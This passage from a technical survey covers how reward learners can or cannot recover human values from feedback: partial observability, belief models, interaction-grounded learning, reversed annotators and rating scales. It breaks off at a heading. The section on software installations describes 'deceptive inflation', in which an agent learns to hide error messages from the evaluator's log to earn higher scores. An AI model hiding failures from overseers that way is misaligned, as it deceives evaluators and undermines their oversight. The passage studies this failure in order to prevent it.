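This ambiguity can extend even to which outcome is best. Suppose there are three outcomes and two of them look alike to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues show that, for either of those two, some return function fits the feedback and ranks that outcome first, even if it is really the worst of the three. Knowing $B$ can even make things worse. If the lookalikes are equally bad and the third outcome is better, a standard learner gets all three returns right, while a learner that models the beliefs correctly might choose a return function that ranks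 one of the bad outcomes first. The second learner needs a safe way to choose among the functions that fit, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

A view that is sometimes wrong causes less trouble than a view that never distinguishes two outcomes. Suppose a task succeeds or fails with equal probability, and a green or red light reports the result correctly two thirds of the time. If success is worth 2 and failure is worth −1, the evaluator scores green at 1 and red at 0, and prefers green to red 73% of the time. The learner can recover the true difference of 3 by multiplying the difference in scores by 3. Even if the learner knows only what really happened and not which light the evaluator saw, it can recover the true difference from how often the evaluator prefers a success to a failure, which is 58% of the time.

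When there are more outcomes, scores based on noisy signals can still fail to determine the returns. Suppose the probability of each signal after a partial success is halfway between its probabilities after success and failure, and the evaluator thinks all three outcomes equally likely beforehand. If the learner adds 1 to the returns of success and failure and subtracts 2 from that of partial success, no score changes. Someone who saw many independent signals of one outcome could work out which outcome it was, but scores based on single signals would not determine the three returns, no matter how many there were.

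### Two software installations

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. In one example, it installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip, and can then try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the chip. It can install CUDA openly or use a command that hides error messages. These are the returns when the evaluator has a mild dislike of hidden errors:

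| After installing the drivers, the agent... | The log shows | Return |
|---|---|---|
| stops | drivers installed | 1 |
| installs CUDA openly and succeeds | drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| installs CUDA openly and fails | drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| hides errors and succeeds | drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| hides errors and fails | drivers installed | −5 |

Suppose the evaluator sees a log that shows only the drivers and thinks there is a 50% chance that it conceals a failure. They score it at $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$, which is better than the −4 they give to an open failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, installing it openly has an average return of 3.5 and hiding errors has an average return of 3. But the evaluator's scores for hiding errors average 4.5, so a standard learner trains the agent to hide them.

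Even a learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can't work out the return the evaluator assigns to each kind of success. Both kinds produce the same log, so the learner can infer only a weighted average of their returns from the evaluator's choices. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two kinds are equally likely and doesn't care which occurs, valuing each at 11. Its choices would fit equally well with returns of 1 for an open success and 21 for a success with hidden errors. An agent trained on the second pair would hide errors, because this would seem to earn 8 on average, while installing openly would seem to earn −1.5.

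The drivers-only log can cause a second ambiguity. The agent can also hide a failed attempt to install CUDA before the drivers, which leaves the log empty. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator is equally suspicious of an empty log and a drivers-only log, so the difference between the two scores reflects only the value of the drivers, which the learner could already calculate from visible failures. If the evaluator were 50% suspicious of one log and 20% suspicious of the other, the hidden failure would affect the two scores by different amounts, and the learner could calculate the return of the hidden failure.

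In the other example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log shows only errors, so the evaluator can't distinguish a successful NumPy installation from stopping after Python. The agent can choose a verbose log that also shows success, but the evaluator finds it annoying. Stopping after Python is worth 1, installing NumPy with the default log is worth 6, and installing it with the verbose log is worth 5.

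This time a learner that knows the beliefs can recover every return:

- If the agent tries to install NumPy before Python, it fails visibly and scores 1 less than if it had done nothing. A failure therefore costs 1.
- If it installs Python and then visibly fails to install NumPy, it scores the same as if it had done nothing. Python is therefore worth 1, which is also the return for stopping there.
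- If the evaluator is 90% confident that a silent log means success, they score that log at 5.5. Solving $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9x = 5.5$ gives a return of 6 for a quiet success.

The learner never saw a log that showed the agent had stopped after Python, so it worked out the return for that case by adding up rewards. This works only if a failure lowers the return by the same amount whether or not Python is already there. If the evaluator minded failures more in one case than the other, the two explanations of the silent log would again fit the feedback equally well.

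### Simulations with known beliefs

Lang and colleagues tested both examples in 2024 with simulated evaluators. They gave one learner the evaluator's beliefs and set up the other as if the evaluator saw everything. The first column shows two percentages, the chance that the installation succeeds and the evaluator's belief about a silent log.

| Setting | Standard learner | Learner that knows the beliefs | Best policy |
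|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA: 50% success, 50% suspect a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Install openly |
| CUDA: 10% success, 90% suspect a hidden failure | Installs openly | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy: 50% success, 90% assume success | Stops | Installs quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy: 50% success, 10% assume success | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly | Install quietly |

The learner that knew the beliefs found the best policy in three of the four settings, and the standard learner found it in none. Both received exact choice probabilities, so sampling error can't explain the failures. The theorem guarantees the two NumPy successes. The third was lucky, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge, because the feedback there also fitted return functions with different best policies.

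The standard learner makes a mistake when it chooses a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't the best. This policy looks better than the truly best one and performs worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. For any policy, that gap equals the average amount by which the evaluator overrates it minus the average amount by which they underrate it. The evaluator must therefore overrate the agent more, underrate it less, or both.

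Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification, and prove that at least one occurs whenever the two policies really differ and a given course of events always produces the same observation. The agent that hides CUDA errors is an example of deceptive inflation, which doesn't require an intention to deceive. The agent that writes a verbose log is an example of overjustification, because it accepts a worse outcome to prove that it did its job.

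### Slightly wrong beliefs

In practice, a developer would know an evaluator's beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in $B$ lead to small errors in the inferred returns, as long as there is no ambiguity under the true $B$. Let $M$ and $m$ be the largest and smallest factors by which $B$ can stretch a possible return function, and let $\rho$ be an upper limit on the same kind of stretching by the error in $B$. If $\rho \le \sqrt{M^2 + m^2/2} - M$, then

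$$\|\tilde G - G\| \;\le\; \rho\,\|G\|\,\frac{M}{m^2}\left(\frac{12M^2}{m^2} + 1\right).$$

The important quantity is $m$, which is close to zero when two different return functions produce nearly the same scores. In the example with the lights, $M = 1$ and $m = 1/3$, so the theorem covers errors up to $\rho = 0.027$. If a learner assumes the light is right 68% of the time when it is actually right two thirds of the time, its error is just inside this limit. It infers a difference of 2.78 between success and failure instead of 3, an error of 7%.

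The formula would allow an error 26 times the size of $G$, which is far too loose to reassure a developer. It is useful because it shows that the error disappears as the assumed beliefs approach the true ones. If the light were less informative, a small mistake about its accuracy would matter much more. For example, if the light were right 51% of the time and the learner assumed 52%, the inferred difference would be half the true one.

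### Can feedback reveal the beliefs as well?

The theorem assumes $B$ is known, but a developer usually has only the feedback. The feedback depends on the product $BG$, so a change in beliefs can cancel a change in values. The robot-hand evaluator who is 90% sure of a grasp and values it at 2 gives the same score as one who is 30% sure and values it at 6. A 60% approval rate involves the same kind of trade-off, but returns leave even more possibilities open because they have no upper limit, while an approval probability can't exceed 1.

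The learner can't even tell which outcome the evaluator wants. A second evaluator might value hovering at 2 and holding at 0, and be 90% sure that the hand is hovering. They would also score the video at 1.8. Only one of the two evaluators was fooled by the video, but both have the same feedback law, so the two-world bound applies to any attempt to tell them apart from these choices.

We can construct such ties whenever each of the evaluator's true scores lies between the lowest and highest returns that another return function gives to events the evaluator might have in mind. A belief that mixes the lowest-return and highest-return events in the right proportion then reproduces the score exactly. Without restrictions on $B$, the feedback therefore rules out only return functions for which some score falls outside this range.

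A reasonable restriction is that the evaluator never believes in events that contradict what they see. This rules out, for example, someone who watches a clear miss and believes that the hand is holding the ball. The restriction identifies the returns of fully visible events up to a constant, but it doesn't separate belief from value for events that look alike, which caused the problem.

### State-dependent utility

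Decision theorists know this trade-off as the problem of state-dependent utility. In the theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954, a person chooses between acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. If their choices satisfy Savage's axioms, they choose as if they were maximising expected utility, with a unique probability for each state. But the probabilities are unique only if the value of a result doesn't depend on the state. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of state $s$, and let $u(s,x)$ be the value of result $x$ in that state. Then for any other positive probabilities $q(s)$,

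$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,x_s) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,x_s)\right].$$

A person with beliefs $q$ and the values in the brackets makes exactly the same choices as a person with beliefs $p$ and values $u$.

For example, a farmer might be indifferent between receiving a small sum if it rains and receiving the same sum if it stays dry. They may think rain and dry weather are equally likely, or they may think rain has a probability of one third but that money would be worth twice as much to them after rain had ruined the harvest. Offering them many more bets on the weather might not tell us which is true.

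To settle such cases, Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni both looked for evidence that ordinary bets on fixed states don't provide. Drèze considered people who can influence which state occurs, since the effort they put into making a state more likely indicates how much they value it. Karni and colleagues considered what people would choose if someone told them the probabilities.

### Observations that separate belief from value

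A developer can use similar methods with the robot hand. The most direct is to add a second camera, so that the evaluator can see whether the hand is holding the ball. Comparisons of these clearer videos identify the returns of holding, hovering and missing. If those returns are 2, 0 and 0, the score of 1.8 for the original video implies that the evaluator was 90% sure the hand was holding the ball.

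If the original video has three possible explanations, a developer can infer less about the evaluator's beliefs from its score. Suppose the hand might also be pushing the ball, which is worth 1. An evaluator who scores the video at 1 may be certain that the hand is pushing, or may think that holding and hovering are equally likely. But a developer who only wants the returns doesn't need to know which of these the evaluator believes, having already identified the returns from the clearer videos.

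Giving evaluators full views often may be impractical, so Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few of them with partial views, which are easier to provide. They also suggest letting evaluators question the AI system about what they can't see, although the developer would then have to find out what the system believes and translate that into terms people understand.

It is cheaper to ask evaluators to state their beliefs, as Manski proposes. An honest answer of 90% gives the learner that row of $B$, but still leaves the returns of holding and hovering tied. A second video with a different level of uncertainty can break the tie. If the evaluator is 50% sure of a grasp there and scores the video at 1, the learner has two equations:

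$$0.9\,G(\text{hold}) + 0.1\,G(\text{hover}) = 1.8, \qquad 0.5\,G(\text{hold}) + 0.5\,G(\text{hover}) = 1.$$

Their only solution is 2 for holding and 0 for hovering. Without the stated beliefs, the second video would have added an equation but also another unknown belief, so it wouldn't have helped.

The developer could also pay the evaluator a small bonus for accurate probabilities. This works only if the bonus is worth the same to the evaluator whatever the hand did. That assumption is much more plausible for a simulated robot than for the farmer with the ruined harvest.

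The developer could follow Karni and tell evaluators that the hand was holding the ball in nine out of ten videos like this one. Evaluators who trust that figure would then believe there is a 90% chance that the hand is holding the ball. The developer could also follow Drèze and let evaluators spend part of their bonus on increasing the chance of a real grasp. An evaluator who wants the robot to hold the ball might pay for this, but one who wants it to hover would not.

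All these methods, like showing a supervisor answers they know to be accurate, assume that the evaluator's values stay the same throughout. But asking an evaluator to estimate the chance of a grasp might make them care more about grasping.

### Beliefs about features

The belief matrix quickly becomes unmanageable. An agent that runs thousands of commands has an enormous number of possible histories, and no evaluator assigns a probability to each one. Lang and Forré assume instead that people think about features, such as whether some code is valid or has a security flaw. Let $\lambda_i(s)$ be how strongly feature $i$ is really present in a course of events, let $\epsilon_i(o)$ be how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present, and let $R_i$ be how much they like it. Then

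$$G(s) = \sum_i \lambda_i(s)\,R_i, \qquad \text{score}(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\,R_i.$$

A human belief model consists of the list of features, the functions $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, and any restrictions on the values $R$. For most of the theory, Lang and Forré assume that evaluators report their scores directly instead of making comparisons. If the learner is given the belief model, it can search for values $R$ that reproduce the scores and calculate the returns from those values.

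The model is complete, meaning there is no ambiguity, if all values that reproduce the scores also give the same returns. This is guaranteed if the true features of each possible history are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator believed they saw. In particular, the evaluator must sometimes notice every feature that affects the returns.

Lang and Forré give the example of an evaluator who reviews code and cares about security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One sample has a security flaw, but the evaluator misses it. Since they never believe they are looking at a security flaw, their scores are consistent with any value they might assign to one, including a large positive value. Adding a single sample in which they notice a security flaw makes the model complete.

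Suppose the evaluator gives 2 to valid code with a flaw they missed, and −3 to valid code with a flaw they noticed. A learner that knows which flaw they missed infers that valid code is worth 2 and that a noticed flaw lowers the score by 5. If the learner thinks they noticed both, it sees two samples with the same features and different scores. If it already knows that valid code is worth 2 and averages the two scores, it concludes that a flaw lowers the score by only 2.5. The learner can therefore infer the right penalty even when the evaluator misses some flaws, but only if it knows which ones they caught.

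Prior knowledge about values can also make a model complete. In Lang and Forré's small grid example, the evaluator watches a robot hand and a button from below and can't tell some scenes from their mirror images. A reward of $+1$ for pressing in one scene and $-1$ for pressing in its mirror image cancels out in every score, so the learner can't rule it out. If the learner assumes that people value mirror images equally, the ambiguity disappears.

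### Belief models that cover the true one

A developer is unlikely to know the exact features in an evaluator's mind. Lang and Forré prove that a different model can be good enough if it covers the true one. A model covers the true one if, for any values the evaluator might have, it has some values that produce the same returns and the same scores. At least one set of values in the model therefore fits the evaluator's scores and gives the correct returns. If the model is also complete, all sets of values that fit the scores give the same returns, so any of them gives the correct returns.

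In the grid example, the evaluator might treat all rotations and reflections of a scene as a single feature. The learner can use a separate feature for each version of the scene, as long as it requires their rewards to be equal. The learner's model then covers the evaluator's and is complete, although their lists of features differ.

A model that covers the true one is at least as ambiguous as the true one, and extra features can make it more ambiguous. A developer who includes as many features as possible to ensure coverage therefore risks adding ambiguity. For example, if the learner drops the requirement that mirror images have equal rewards, its model still covers the evaluator's but is no longer complete.

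Covering also doesn't recover beliefs from feedback alone. Lang and Forré point out that a model with a single feature, "goodness", could always explain every score as the amount of goodness the evaluator believes is there. This model can represent any returns and any feedback, but nobody could specify it without already knowing the returns. A belief model is useful only if it is easier to find out what the evaluator believes than what they value.

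### Building a belief model from a foundation model

Lang and Forré propose getting the features from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data. Such networks seem to represent many human concepts linearly, meaning a weighted sum of their internal activations indicates how strongly a concept is present. If this is true of the concepts an evaluator uses, the activations could serve as the features without anyone listing those concepts.

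The learner would first give a version of the network only what the evaluator saw, and learn which weighted sum of the activations predicts the evaluator's scores. It would then give the network the full history and apply the same weights to calculate the return. With the robot hand, the network would first receive the misleading video, and its activations might represent a probable grasp, which the learner would associate with a high score. When the network received the hand's true position, its activations would represent hovering instead, and the score should fall.

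For this to work, the network has to make the same mistakes as the evaluator when given the same evidence. This is plausible if the important information is missing from the video, because a more capable observer couldn't see it either. In that case the procedure is ordinary RLHF, except that during training the reward model is given only what the evaluator saw. Standard RLHF can go wrong here because the reward model is given the full history and learns to associate the evaluator's approval with hidden failures.

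The problem is harder when the evaluator can see the information but doesn't understand it, as with a visible security flaw. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They consider this the most speculative part of the proposal. A prompt might change what the network writes without changing what it represents internally, since researchers can sometimes tell from a network's activations whether a statement is true even when the network's answer is false. An earlier version of the network might not make the same mistakes as a person.

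Comparisons are also less informative than scores here, because they don't reveal whether a constant has been added to every score. This is harmless with a belief matrix because each row adds up to 1. A network's activations don't have a fixed total, so the added constant could change the inferred returns by different amounts for different histories.

Lang and Forré present no experiments, but suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs the researchers have chosen. In small environments, researchers could calculate the ambiguity in advance, vary how much the evaluator sees, and check whether the learner fails when the theory predicts. They could then separately test the assumption about shared mistakes by comparing the features that a prompted or less capable network represents with those people report seeing.

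## The learner does not know what the feedback signals mean

When a developer labels two buttons "good" and "bad", the learner knows what each press means. But people also react in ways that nobody has labelled, such as gestures, private catchphrases, or brain activity picked up by a sensor. The learner then has to work out what these signals mean as well as what the supervisor wants.

Suppose a household robot can bring tea or coffee, and its owner responds by rapping on the table once or twice. The owner raps once after 90% of teas and 20% of coffees. If one rap means "good", the owner usually wants tea. If one rap means "bad", the owner is pleased with only 10% of teas but 80% of coffees, and usually wants coffee. The robot can infer that the owner feels differently about the two drinks, but not which one they prefer, however many drinks it brings.

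Noise in the signals doesn't help. If $R(a)$ is the chance that action $a$ pleases the owner, the probability of signal $y$ is

$$P(y \mid a) = R(a)\,P(y \mid \text{pleased}) + (1 - R(a))\,P(y \mid \text{displeased}).$$

Replacing $R$ with $1-R$ and swapping the two signal distributions leaves this sum unchanged. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) notes that every environment therefore has a counterpart with the same feedback law and the opposite rewards, so the two-world bound applies. A similar reversal can happen when a learner infers both goals and planning habits from demonstrations.

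### Interaction-grounded learning

Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, showed that a learner can break this symmetry if it knows that random actions usually fail. Each round of their problem has four steps:

1. The learner sees a context $x$, such as the time of day.
2. It chooses one of $K$ actions.
3. The action succeeds or fails. This is the latent reward $r$, which is 1 or 0 and which the learner never sees.
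4. The learner receives a signal $y$, such as a sound or an image.

The learner looks for a policy $\pi$ and a decoder $\psi$, which turns each signal into an estimate, between 0 and 1, of whether the action succeeded. It maximises the improvement in average decoded reward over a policy that it knows to be bad, usually random choice. It can't maximise the average alone, because a decoder that always gives 1 would get a perfect score.

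The main assumption is that the signal depends only on whether the action succeeded. Once we know that, the context and the action tell us nothing more about the signal. Let $\psi_1$ and $\psi_0$ be the decoder's average output after successes and failures, and let $V(\pi)$ be the policy's true success rate. The policy's average decoded reward is then $V(\pi)\psi_1 + (1-V(\pi))\psi_0$, and its improvement over the bad policy is

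$$\big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,(\psi_1 - \psi_0).$$

This is positive for a good policy with a correct decoder, but also for a policy worse than random with a reversed decoder.

Now suppose the robot can bring ten drinks, and the owner wants exactly one of them at a time. Random choice succeeds 10% of the time. A perfect policy with the correct decoder scores $(1 - 0.1) \times 1 = 0.9$, while a policy that always fails, with the reversed decoder, scores $(0 - 0.1) \times (-1) = 0.1$. The robot therefore chooses the correct pair. Random drinks produce one rap 10% of the time and two raps 90% of the time, and the robot knows that random drinks are usually wrong, so one rap must mean "good".

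With $K$ drinks, the two scores are $1 - 1/K$ and $1/K$. They are equal at $K = 2$, so this method can't help the robot that chooses between tea and coffee. That robot would need some other policy that it knows to be bad.

Counting signals isn't always enough to identify which one means success, even with ten actions. Xie and colleagues describe ten environments where each success produces a picture of one particular digit, and each failure produces a picture of one of the other nine at random. If the learner acts at random, every digit appears 10% of the time in all ten environments, so a learner that only sorts the pictures into groups can't find the success digit.

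The full method can identify the success digit because it also uses the contexts and actions. If 3 is the success digit, some policy can produce a 3 every time, which is 0.9 better than random. The best policy for producing 7s fails every time, which yields a 7 in one ninth of cases and is only 0.011 better than random.

In their 2021 experiment, the learner named handwritten digits and received a picture of a 1 when it was right and a 0 when it was wrong. After 60,000 random guesses, it reached 82% accuracy. A learner that saw the reward directly reached 86%, and one trained on the correct labels reached 91%. The pictures of 1s and 0s were easy to tell apart. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2024) notes that the original guarantee relies on such a clear separation and on strict independence from context and action.

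### Signals that also depend on the action

The learner must assume something about the signals. Xie, Saran and colleagues prove this with a signal that only repeats the context and the action, as if the owner always said "it's morning and you brought tea". Someone who knew the owner's tastes could work out from this sentence whether the owner was pleased. But the robot already knew the time and the drink, so its records are consistent with any tastes. An algorithm that succeeds with one owner must therefore fail with some other owner who has different tastes but says the same things.

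The 2021 assumption excludes this case, but it also excludes many ordinary reactions. For example, if a person decides whether a number on a screen is the right one, a brain scan will reflect both the number and the decision.

The original method can fail badly here. Another example from 2022 has ten contexts and ten actions, and each action is right in one context. Action $a$ produces signal $a$ when it is wrong and signal $a+1$ when it is right, except that action 10 produces signal 1 when it is right. A perfect policy produces every signal equally often, as random choice does, so it scores zero with any decoder. But a learner that always takes action 1 and treats signal 1 as praise scores 0.8, although it is wrong 90% of the time.

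The revised method allows the signal to depend on the action as well as on success, but not on the context beyond that. It treats each action separately, and looks for a predictor based on the context and a decoder based on the signal whose outputs rise and fall together. Their covariance is proportional to

$$(f_1 - f_0)(\psi_1 - \psi_0),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the predictor's average outputs when the action succeeds and fails. Reversing both the predictor and the decoder leaves the product unchanged, so every action now has its own sign problem. Ten actions allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of signs.

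To choose among the possible decoders, the learner needs to know whether some baseline way of using each action succeeds more or less than half the time. If an action usually fails when the learner picks it at random, a decoder that reports mostly successes for it must be backwards, so the learner flips its output.

In 2022, Xie and colleagues tested this on 83 large classification data sets, with signals that contained both the action and the reward. The revised method averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 12% for the original and 58% for a learner that saw the reward. They also simulated brain scans of a person thinking of one of three numbers. The revised method identified the number 89% of the time with 1% noise and 64% with 10% noise, while the original stayed at chance.

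### Codes that vary between users

People may also use the same signal in opposite ways. One user might write "fine" when satisfied and another when annoyed. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) allows a signal's meaning to depend on the context, which can include who the user is. Its method also handles multi-turn conversations where the user reacts only at the end.

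Their learner chooses its final action at random, then infers from the signal which action probably caused it. Suppose there are five actions, one of which succeeds 90% of the time and the others 10%. After a success, the probability that the learner took the best action is $0.9/(0.9 + 4 \times 0.1) = 69\%$. After a failure, that probability is 3%, and each of the other actions has a probability of 24%. A signal that points strongly to one action therefore indicates success. The learner can make this inference separately for each context, so the method still works when the same signal means praise from one user and a complaint from another.

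This still requires most actions to fail. The success rates in a given situation must add up to less than half the number of actions, and the best action must stand out enough from the rest. In the example, the success rates add up to 1.3, well below the limit of 2.5.

Some conversations get stuck in a state where every reply is equally good or bad. The user's reactions are then the same whatever the learner does, so they don't reveal whether the user is always or never satisfied. Zhang and colleagues assume that the developer supplies the value of these states, for example zero for a chatbot that can only answer "I don't know".

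In a simulation where the signal was reversed in 30% of episodes, the learner's success rate approached 70%, close to the best possible rate of 73%. On two-turn dialogues about booking restaurants and films, the rate reached 95%. The dialogues came from existing data sets, with wrong replies written by a language model, so this experiment doesn't test whether live users react as the method assumes.

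### A short list of possible tasks

Researchers in robotics and brain-computer interfaces had earlier broken the symmetry with a different kind of knowledge, a list of tasks the person might have in mind. Grizou (2019) built a vault to demonstrate this in *The Open Vault Challenge*. To enter each digit of the code, the user looks at a screen where some digits are yellow and others grey, and presses a button to report the colour of the digit they are thinking of. The buttons have no labels, and only the user knows which ones mean yellow.

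For each digit, the vault's program labels every press with the digit's colour at the time, as if the user had that digit in mind. Each button always gets the same colour when the digit is right, while a wrong digit soon gives the same button both colours. If there is one button per colour and the screen assigns colours at random, a given wrong digit has a 1 in 512 chance of remaining consistent through ten screens. But if two digits always had opposite colours, the program could never distinguish them, because switching digits and reversing the code would explain the same presses.

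The choice of actions matters for robots too. *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot in a T-shaped corridor whose user wants it to reach either the left or the right end. If the robot only moves left and right along the top, the feedback fits a user who wants left and uses one code just as well as a user who wants right and uses the reverse code. If it only moves up and down the stem, it learns the code, because moving up is correct for both goals, but it learns nothing about the goal. If it makes both kinds of move, it learns both the code and the goal. An earlier system by Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer needed some signals with known meanings to start.

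Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015) tested this situation in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*. Eight people watched a cursor move around a five-by-five grid while scalp electrodes recorded their brain responses to each move, which differ when a person sees a mistake. The interface was given the 25 cells as possible goals, but not which cell was the goal or what that person's "mistake" signal looked like.

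Opposite corners of such a grid are hard to tell apart, because every move towards one corner is a move away from the other. The researchers therefore gave the cursor an extra action, which indicated that it had reached the goal. Using it in the middle of the grid is a mistake whichever corner is the goal, so the response is a known example of an error signal. They also used the fact that error signals have more power on average.

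The interface reached its first goal after 165 actions on average. The standard method, which begins with about 200 calibration trials, took 306 in simulations. Within 500 actions, the interface reached 6.9 correct goals and 1.5 wrong ones, compared with 4.0 and 0.1 for the standard method. So skipping calibration saved time but caused more errors. It also required people to keep the same goal until the cursor reached it.

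These methods work because the list of tasks leaves out most tasks that are the same as a listed one but with right and wrong moves swapped. If the list included every possible pattern of right and wrong moves, the same feedback with the signals' meanings reversed would always fit some other task on the list.

### Experts of unknown reliability

A supervisor who compares clips may also have a reversed code. For example, they may think they are supposed to click the clip that should be removed. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, consider several experts, some of whom may be careless or reversed. Expert $k$ prefers clip $i$ to clip $j$ with probability

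$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[R(i) - R(j)]\big),$$

where $R$ is the clip's return and $\alpha_k$ is a trust weight. The weight works like $\beta$ in Boltzmann-rational choice, except that it can be negative, which means that the expert tends to pick the worse clip.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the returns and weights only up to the change

$$R' = aR + b, \qquad \alpha_k' = \alpha_k / a,$$

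where $b$ can be any number and $a$ can be any number except zero, including a negative one. The proof requires a chain of comparisons linking all the clips. It also requires overlap between the experts, since two experts who never judge the same pair could have separate scales. Setting the largest weight to size 1 removes the free scale, and $b$ doesn't affect any comparison, but the sign remains open.

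Suppose three experts choose A over B 70% of the time and a fourth does so 30% of the time. Either A is better and the fourth expert's answers are reversed, or B is better and the other three experts' answers are reversed. Asking the same experts for more comparisons won't show which is true.

Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable experts outnumber reversed ones. Their learner initially gives every clip the same return and every expert the same positive trust. The first update therefore follows the majority, and later updates reduce the trust in experts who disagree with it. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one reversed, the learner found the right sign every time, but with one reliable expert and three reversed, it always found the wrong sign.

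The starting point matters because both signs fit the data equally well. When the learner started with large random returns instead of zeros, it found the right sign in only 36% of runs with three reliable experts, because it often kept whichever sign the initial values favoured. A developer who knows that a particular expert is reliable, or who knows the answers to a few comparisons, could determine the sign without assuming anything about the majority.

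The weights also don't show why an expert disagrees. Flipping an expert's answers recovers what they meant if they misread the instructions, but trains the system to do what they don't want if they understood the instructions and have opposite values. An expert who reverses half their answers at random produces the same distribution of feedback as one who tosses a coin, so both should get a weight of zero.

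### Unknown cut points on a rating scale

Rating scales can be reversed as well. In German schools, 1 is the best mark, so an annotator educated there might rate the best answer 1 out of 5. Even when everyone agrees that 5 is best, the learner doesn't know how good an answer has to be to get a 4.

Suppose an annotator values an answer at $v$ and gives it at least grade $g$ when $v$ is above a cut point $\tau_g$. Adding 1 to all their values and cut points changes none of their grades. So when one annotator gives an answer a 4 and another gives it a 3, the first may like the answer more or may just be more lenient, and repeated ratings don't separate the two explanations.

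Average ratings can mislead even if all annotators share the same cut points. Suppose two chatbot answers receive these ratings:

| Answer | Bad | Fine | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| B | 42% | 26% | 32% |

If we score the grades 1, 2 and 3, A averages 2.00 and B averages 1.90. If we score them 1, 2 and 4, A averages 2.16 and B averages 2.22. The ratings don't show which spacing is right.

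A common alternative is the ordered probit model, which assumes that the values behind the grades follow a normal distribution. With cut points at 0 and 1, these ratings imply a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for A, and a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for B, so A seems better. But if the true values are $e^v$ instead of $v$, the cut points become 1 and 2.72, every rating stays the same, and the means become 1.87 for A and 4.16 for B.

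Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, make this argument about surveys that ask people whether they are "very", "pretty" or "not too" happy. They show that researchers using the usual models can't tell which of two groups is happier on average unless the variances are exactly equal. When they are equal, the group with the higher mean is more likely to exceed any given level of happiness, so stretching the scale can't reverse the order. If the variances differ, each group is more likely than the other to exceed some levels, and some way of stretching the scale reverses the order.

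This affects well-known findings. Bond and Lang show, for example, that whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether happiness follows a normal or a lognormal distribution. A developer who compares two chatbots, A and B, by their average rating faces the same problem if one divides users more. The developer can still say that 84% of ratings for A were at least "fine", compared with 58% for B, since that doesn't depend on the spacing between ratings.

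### Anchoring vignettes

In 2004, Gary King and colleagues proposed a way to compare people who use a rating scale differently. Everyone rates their own situation and the same short descriptions of hypothetical people, called anchoring vignettes. In one of their surveys, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did. When the researchers compared each person's answer with their ratings of the vignettes, the order of the two countries reversed.

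Reference answers could do the same job for chatbots. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate three reference answers and one new answer out of 5:

| Annotator | Weak reference | Middling reference | Strong reference | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Ana gave the new answer a higher rating than Ben did. But she judged it equal to the middling reference, while Ben placed it between the middling and strong references. Ben seems to think more highly of the answer and to mark more strictly.

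That conclusion needs two assumptions. The first is response consistency, which means that people apply the same cut points to the references as to everything else. Ben might violate this by judging answers more harshly when he knows they are only there for calibration. The second is vignette equivalence, which means that everyone perceives each reference as having the same quality, apart from random error.

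Suppose instead that Ben has the same cut points as Ana, but knows that all three references contain an outdated medical claim. He then rates them lower because he thinks they are worse, and his 3 for the new answer reflects a lower opinion than Ana's 4. His ratings are identical in both cases, so asking him to rate the references again wouldn't help. Some violations would be visible, such as Ben ranking the weak reference above the strong one. A developer could also ask both annotators to check the facts in the references first.

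Even if both assumptions hold, vignettes only put Ana's and Ben's opinions in a common order. Ben ranks the new answer higher than Ana does, but we don't know by how much, because replacing every value $v$ with $e^v$ for both of them would leave all eight ratings unchanged. To average their opinions, the learner also needs the distances between the reference points. Anchor-guided reward models assume these distances.

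## Two rules fit every label

Most annotators work from written guidelines. Suppose the guidelines ask for "the answer that gives the user more". One annotator might take this to mean the longer answer, and another the more informative one. The learner has to infer which rule a particular annotator is using from that person's labels for 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers. In every pair, the longer answer is also the more informative one.

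If the annotator follows their rule 70% of the time, both rules predict that about 700 of the 1,000 labels will favor the longer, more informative answer. Even if the annotator relabeled every pair a hundred times, the two rules would still give each label the same probability. The labels show how reliably the annotator follows the rule, but not which rule it is. A developer who guesses the wrong rule may train a chatbot to pad its answers.

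This tie comes from the choice of pairs. The two rules have different feedback laws because they differ on pairs of a rambling answer and a short, informative one, but the learner hasn't collected any pairs like that.

### When the rules disagree on 50 pairs

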